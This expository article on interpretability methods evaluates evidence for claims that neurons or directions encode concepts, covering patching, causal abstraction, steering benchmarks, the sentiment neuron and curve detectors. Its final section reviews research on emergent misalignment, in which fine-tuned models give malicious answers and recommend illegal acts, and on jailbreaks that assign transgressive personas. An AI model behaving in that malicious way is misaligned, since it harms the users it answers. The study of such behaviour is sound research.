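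Researchers hardly disagree about the measurements themselves. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching in the residual stream produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in the MLP. They traced most of the signal to the attention heads in layer 8.

The two-number layer shows that the interpretation is still open. Its second number equals the value along one diagonal minus the value along the other, divided by √2, so one could say that both diagonals encode the concept and that their effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that no patch of the whole layer can rule this out. They find it implausible because their account predicts such a pair of directions in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network, and because such a pair appears even with random weights. They also acknowledge that their view treats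 neurons and MLPs as meaningful boundaries. After a suitable rotation of the tiny network's hidden layer, the illusory direction takes the role of the third unit.

The cancelling account does little to support the claim that a network uses v as a sign of a concept, because in an unmodified run the concept still has no effect through that layer. Anyone making the claim should patch the whole layer as well as v. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, which everything computed earlier at a token has to pass through, and checking which parts of the network write to the direction and which read from it.

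### Algorithms that fit random networks

Causal abstraction extends patching from one direction to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and assigns each variable to a part of a layer's activations. If the network implements the algorithm, swapping one of these parts between two inputs should change the network's output in the same way that swapping the matching variable changes the algorithm's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

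An alignment map φ determines what counts as a part. The researcher turns the activation vector x into φ(x), swaps some coordinates of φ(x) and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search restricts φ to rotations and reflections, so every part is a set of directions. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, however complicated.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof has further conditions, chiefly that every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors and has, for each possible answer, a vector that leads to it. An unrestricted map can identify the input from its vector and calculate the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, it can select a vector that later layers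 happen to turn into the right answer.

The proof assumes a network that can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested models with random weights, which cannot do it. They trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task with two names and an algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. The maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on the models with random weights. In a separate test on a small random network, where the task was to tell whether pairs of inputs were equal, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent.

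Restricting the map to linear functions removes most of the problem. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so a linear map may also learn some of the task on its own. A linear map will also miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly.

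Testing on new inputs gives some protection without that assumption. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a comparison with randomised networks, which would also reveal such a map, much as random tags reveal a probe that memorises. A claim about one neuron chosen in advance is much less prone to this problem because there is no map to train.

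### Steering as a test of descriptions

If a direction's description is correct and the model uses the direction accordingly, raising the value along it should make the model write about the described concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders had learned from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered ordinary instructions while being steered, and another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

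The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Half of the instructions were used to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The learned features did worse than the direction given by the difference in average activations with and without the concept. That direction was among the best at detecting concepts in text but fell well short of prompting at producing them, so how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. The only method working on activations that came close to prompting and fine-tuning trains a direction for detection and steering together.

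A low score does not settle what a direction encodes, because the description may be wrong, later layers may make little use of the direction, or the strength needed to steer may ruin the text. Prompting is a demanding baseline for judging whether steering is useful, but a model trained to follow instructions can respond well to prompts whatever its directions encode. For claims about encoding, a more relevant baseline is random directions of equal strength, scored on the concept alone. Random or nearly random dictionaries had already come close to trained ones on some tests of editing facts.

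Wrong descriptions explain part of the poor result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features for Gemma 2 using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched a feature to a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag well, as measured by an F1 score adjusted for the tag's rarity. They then dropped features with little expected influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs. Steering with these features worked almost as well as fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, but not as well as prompting.

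The features also tended to produce their labelled topics when Jørgensen and Hansen selected them only by when they were active. This result matters more for encoding, because the labels came entirely from inputs and the changes in the model's writing matched them. It is good evidence about the selected features, but it doesn't show that a typical feature behaves this way, because the procedure keeps only the best matches from a large dictionary.

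Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering would confirm the true label of a feature. This goes too far. They steer by setting a feature's amount fᵢ(x) to a chosen value α and keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which changes the activation vector to

x + (α − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

The vector moves along the direction dᵢ. The encoder, which determines when the feature is active, affects only how far the vector moves. Steering alone would therefore not reveal that a feature that makes a model write about baseball is active on texts about every sport.

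Steering can also work along a dormant direction. In the two-number layer, adding 1 to the second number changes the output, although that number is 0 for every real input. A researcher can check for this problem by comparing the steering strength with the feature's natural range. Suppose a feature never exceeds 40 in ordinary text, and the model starts to write about baseball only when steering raises the feature to 300. Later layers evidently respond to the direction at 300, but this is not evidence that they use a value of 20 as a sign of baseball.

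## Three published claims put through the tests

Three of the best-known claims that a neuron or direction encodes a concept concern the sentiment neuron, the curve detectors and the toxic persona feature. Researchers tested these claims in different ways, so each is well supported in some respects and untested in others.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network without sentiment labels to predict the next byte (roughly the next letter) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network is recurrent, meaning it reads one byte at a time and updates its 4,096 neurons after each one, so their final values summarise the whole text. They then trained simple classifiers on these final values, checked how much each neuron contributed, and found what they called "a single unit which performs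 sentiment analysis".

The main evidence is that a threshold on this one neuron classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. Picking the best of many neurons can't explain such a high score. If all 4,096 had guessed at random on 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, the best would have been right about 56 per cent of the time. The neuron therefore carries information about sentiment.

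Radford and colleagues also inferred from the small gap that the neuron represents "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis". This doesn't follow, because the gap would be just as small if the other neurons held a second copy of that information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested for such a copy by training classifiers with and without the neuron on four sets of reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews each classifier got right.

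| Classifier's input | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Leaving the neuron out lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on the Treebank accuracy rose slightly, so the information is not in this neuron alone. IMDB is also the dataset on which the neuron alone seems to come closest to matching all the neurons together. On the Treebank, a classifier that used only this neuron got 11.5 per cent of reviews wrong, about 40 per cent more mistakes than the 8.2 per cent for a classifier that used them all.

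Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of the classifiers did better than the sentiment neuron. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because each classifier searches for a good direction by fitting 100 weights to the labels, and 100 numbers can hold far more information than one. Their more relevant result is that some other neurons came close to the sentiment neuron's accuracy on their own, which is a good reason not to call it *the* sentiment neuron. Neither paper compares the sentiment neuron with random directions.

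Donnelly and Roegiest call their test an ablation, but they removed the sentiment neuron only from the classifier's input, after the network had processed the review with the neuron intact. In a recurrent network, each neuron's next value can depend on the others' outputs at the previous step, so the remaining neurons may have received their information from the sentiment neuron. To test whether the network depends on the sentiment neuron, a researcher would have to ablate it while the network processes the review.

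The evidence that the network uses the neuron comes from generated text. Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text. At 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products. The training data contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews, so the network would often generate positive reviews anyway. The negative samples are therefore better evidence, although some include praise, and one begins "Great little item". Radford and colleagues published only a handful of samples, did not score them for sentiment, and did not report the effect of fixing other neurons in the same way.

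"Sentiment" may also be too broad a description. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Treebank, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons' final values fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16 per cent. Adding one word to the much longer IMDB reviews made little difference, but adding ten lowered accuracy to between 50 and 54 per cent. When the classifier instead used each neuron's average over the whole review, its accuracy on the Treebank stayed at about 89 per cent with either word added. These classifiers used every neuron, so the test doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron, but that neuron had an unusually large weight in the version based on final values. The result also fits Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment within a review.

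The neuron did pass the retraining test, which many neurons fail. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the network again, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, though with its sign reversed. Radford and colleagues suggest that the architecture may encourage this, because the gates in their network act on each neuron separately, much as a ReLU does. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in later language models a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks, and that intervening on it changes the output. This is evidence that one direction can carry sentiment, but not that the direction is usually a neuron.

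The evidence supports the claim that, in this network, the neuron's value follows the sentiment of recent text in reviews, correctly predicts the sentiment of a whole review in 84 to 92 per cent of cases, and influences the tone of what the network writes next. It does not support the claim that the network stores sentiment only in this neuron.

### The curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) makes four claims about ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. The first is that each neuron responds to curves themselves, not to something that tends to occur with them. The others are that each neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that it has no meaningful second function, and that the ten neurons together cover all orientations. The paper calls the first claim "causality", but it concerns what makes the neurons respond, not what they cause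 in the rest of the network.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379, the neuron Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely, show clocks, so top examples alone could not have established that it responds to curves. They therefore drew their own curves, without clocks or anything else that usually accompanies a curve. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. By varying the drawings, they found that the neuron is sensitive to orientation, tolerates a wide range of radii, and is largely unaffected by colour or by whether the shape is filled in.

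They also tested shapes that are not curves. An angle activated the neuron when one of its sides ran along the curve the neuron responds to most, and the response grew stronger as they rounded the corner into an arc. Straight edges at certain orientations also produced a partial response. These results fit a neuron that responds most strongly to curves and more weakly to shapes that resemble them. However, barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

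To test the neuron on photographs, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing the neuron's activations. He drew the images from every part of the activation range, which guards against the usual problem of judging a neuron only by its top examples. Images that activated the neuron strongly were nearly always curves. But the neuron is rarely strongly active, and most of the images he labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers published no precision-recall curve because they thought labelling errors among the many weak activations would dominate recall.

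Instead, they estimated how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output:

contribution of activation a = a × share of images with activation a

By this measure, 1,000 images with an activation of 10 count as much as 20 images with an activation of 500. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45 per cent to labelling errors and noisy images. As evidence, they present pictures of what excited the neuron in each photograph, which show faint curves missed during labelling. However, the method draws those pictures by weighting the previous layer's neurons by their connections to 3b:379. If those connections are arranged to detect a curve, the picture may show one even when the photograph doesn't. The claim that the neuron has no second function is therefore plausible but less secure than the claim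 that it responds to curves.

The claim about orientations needs a correction. As the researchers rotated the images, each neuron's response rose to a peak, then fell as the next neuron's response rose. But their plots show gaps in the orientations covered, two of them large. They thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, helped to fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and found features that match the known curve neurons and others that fill several of the gaps. One double curve neuron split mainly into two features for single curves and one for double curves. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a larger sparsity penalty, the double curve feature became weaker and the single curve features became stronger. Gorton presents these as early examples, not a systematic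 test, but they suggest that the layer represents some curves along directions that mix several neurons.

The researchers also explained how the network computes the response, which most claims about neurons do not include. Before the ReLU, each curve neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, so a researcher can read from the weights which of them excite it, which inhibit it, and at what positions in the image. The previous layer already contains curve detectors, but unlike the ten neurons, these also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the algorithm from the weights and used its main ideas to build a small network by hand. The hand-built curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations.

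Examples can show that a neuron's high values go with curves, but not how the network produces those values. Building the neuron by hand tests a specific explanation, because the hand-built version would have responded differently if the researchers had misread the weights or overlooked something essential. The hand-built neuron also predicts the trained neuron's response to any image. But testing them on drawn curves can't reveal a second function. If the trained neuron also responded to a certain kind of fur, for example, the hand-built one could match it on every curve and still lack that response. Comparing the two on photographs that produce weak activations would be a better test.

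*Curve Detectors* does not compare curve neurons with random directions or untrained networks. Random directions in the same layer would probably be less cleanly tuned, because each would mix neurons that prefer different orientations. Cammarata and colleagues report finding curve neurons in every vision model they have examined in detail. This partly makes up for the missing controls, because it suggests the neurons are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

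These experiments also don't show what the network uses the neurons for. A researcher could test this by removing the ten neurons, measuring which classes of image the network classifies less accurately, and checking how much of the lost accuracy returns when the hand-built neurons replace them. The responses and the rebuilt algorithm do justify a strong response claim that each of these neurons responds to curves near one orientation through a mechanism people can largely write down.

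### The toxic persona feature

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied it at OpenAI, mainly in the company's GPT-4o, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They claim that one learned feature, the "toxic persona", "most strongly controls emergent misalignment" and can predict whether a model will show it.

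The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the version of GPT-4o that had not yet had chat training. They then compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers, and ranked the features by how much their activation had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. After adjusting the strength for each of the 40, they chose ten. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase in activation and had the strongest effect.

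Several kinds of evidence support the name. Text that strongly activates the feature includes offensive remarks by morally questionable characters and "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules). The feature's highest activation separated jailbreaks that assign the model a transgressive character from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The comparison with other jailbreaks is better evidence for "persona", because a response to toxic text alone would not obviously explain it. But one of the published top examples is a news report about an award for sexist comments, so "offensive remarks" may still describe some of what the feature responds to.

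Steering the original GPT-4o upwards along the feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering fine-tuned models downwards reduced their misalignment. Raising the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas raising a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. A general disturbance of the network would not easily explain this difference.

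Most of the comparison directions were other learned features, and the main steering results include no random directions of the same length. In the first round, the 40 chosen candidates produced more misalignment than the other 960, but some 40 will rank highest in any set, so the size of the difference matters. Wang and colleagues also chose the features using the same 44 prompts they used to measure the main effect, which probably exaggerates it somewhat.

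Steering makes a large change to the activations. At the strength used in the first round, it adds a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation vector. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector from 64 active features. If these were equally strong and at right angles to one another, each feature's contribution would be 1/√64, or 0.125, times as long as the whole vector, so the added vector would be about three times as long as an ordinary feature's contribution. Wang and colleagues limited the strength by requiring that no more than 10 per cent of answers be incoherent, not by the feature's natural range. Steering downwards also differs from ablation, because it subtracts the same amount at every token, even where the feature is inactive. Setting the feature to zero in a misaligned model would test more directly whether the misalignment depends on it.

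Another experiment gives some evidence about why fine-tuning strengthens the feature. Wang and colleagues used steering to strengthen it in the original model, which then predicted the answers better in every training set of bad advice and worse in almost every set of good advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening the feature. The researchers propose that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens a character who would give bad advice, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

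The feature's increase perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the fine-tuning sets in the main experiments. The researchers had picked the feature partly because it rose in nine of those models, which makes this result less impressive. The feature also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the models scored zero for misalignment. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, because misalignment did appear with more bad data, but it also means that a raised value doesn't by itself imply malicious behaviour. Some models that they fine-tuned on human-written text gave both incoherent and misaligned answers, though the feature rose little. They think this is a different phenomenon, in which case the feature predicts only one kind of misalignment.

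Other directions can control misalignment. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Steering along the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models more aligned. The main results on the toxic persona don't include an ablation test like this one, which used a different direction in a different model.

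In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with publicly available weights. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The general pattern therefore isn't unique to GPT-4o, but the variety of features involved makes it less likely that one toxic persona is responsible in every model.

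The GPT-4o results support the claims that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens this feature, that steering the model strongly along the feature's direction is enough to produce malicious answers, and that steering it the opposite way reduces them. They justify "most strongly controls" only as a comparison among the 1,000 candidates from one dictionary.

### The claims against the tests

| Test | Sentiment neuron | Curve neurons | Toxic persona feature |
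|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the concept | Passed on reviews | Passed on drawings and photographs | Passed on jailbreaks that assign a character |
| Examples beyond the top | Passed on reviews | Mixed: strong activations are curves, weak ones often unclear | Partly: full range tested only on prompts |
| Score for the description | 84 to 92% accuracy | Curves supply 55% of total activation; no precision or recall | AUC of 0.96 and 0.93 |
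| Concept found only here | Failed | Learned features fill gaps between the neurons | Failed: other features also produce misalignment |
| Random directions | Not run; only random sets of 100 neurons | Not in *Curve Detectors* | Not in the main steering results |
| Untrained network | Not run | Not in *Curve Detectors* | Not in the main results |
| Recurrence in other networks | Passed, with the sign reversed | Passed informally | Similar features in four other models |
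| Removal from the network | Not run; removed only from the classifier's input | Not in *Curve Detectors* | Not in the main results; steered down instead |
| Changing the value | Tone of the text changed, but nobody scored it | Not in *Curve Detectors* | Misalignment rose and fell as predicted |
| Rebuilding by hand | Not run | Passed on drawn curves | Not run |
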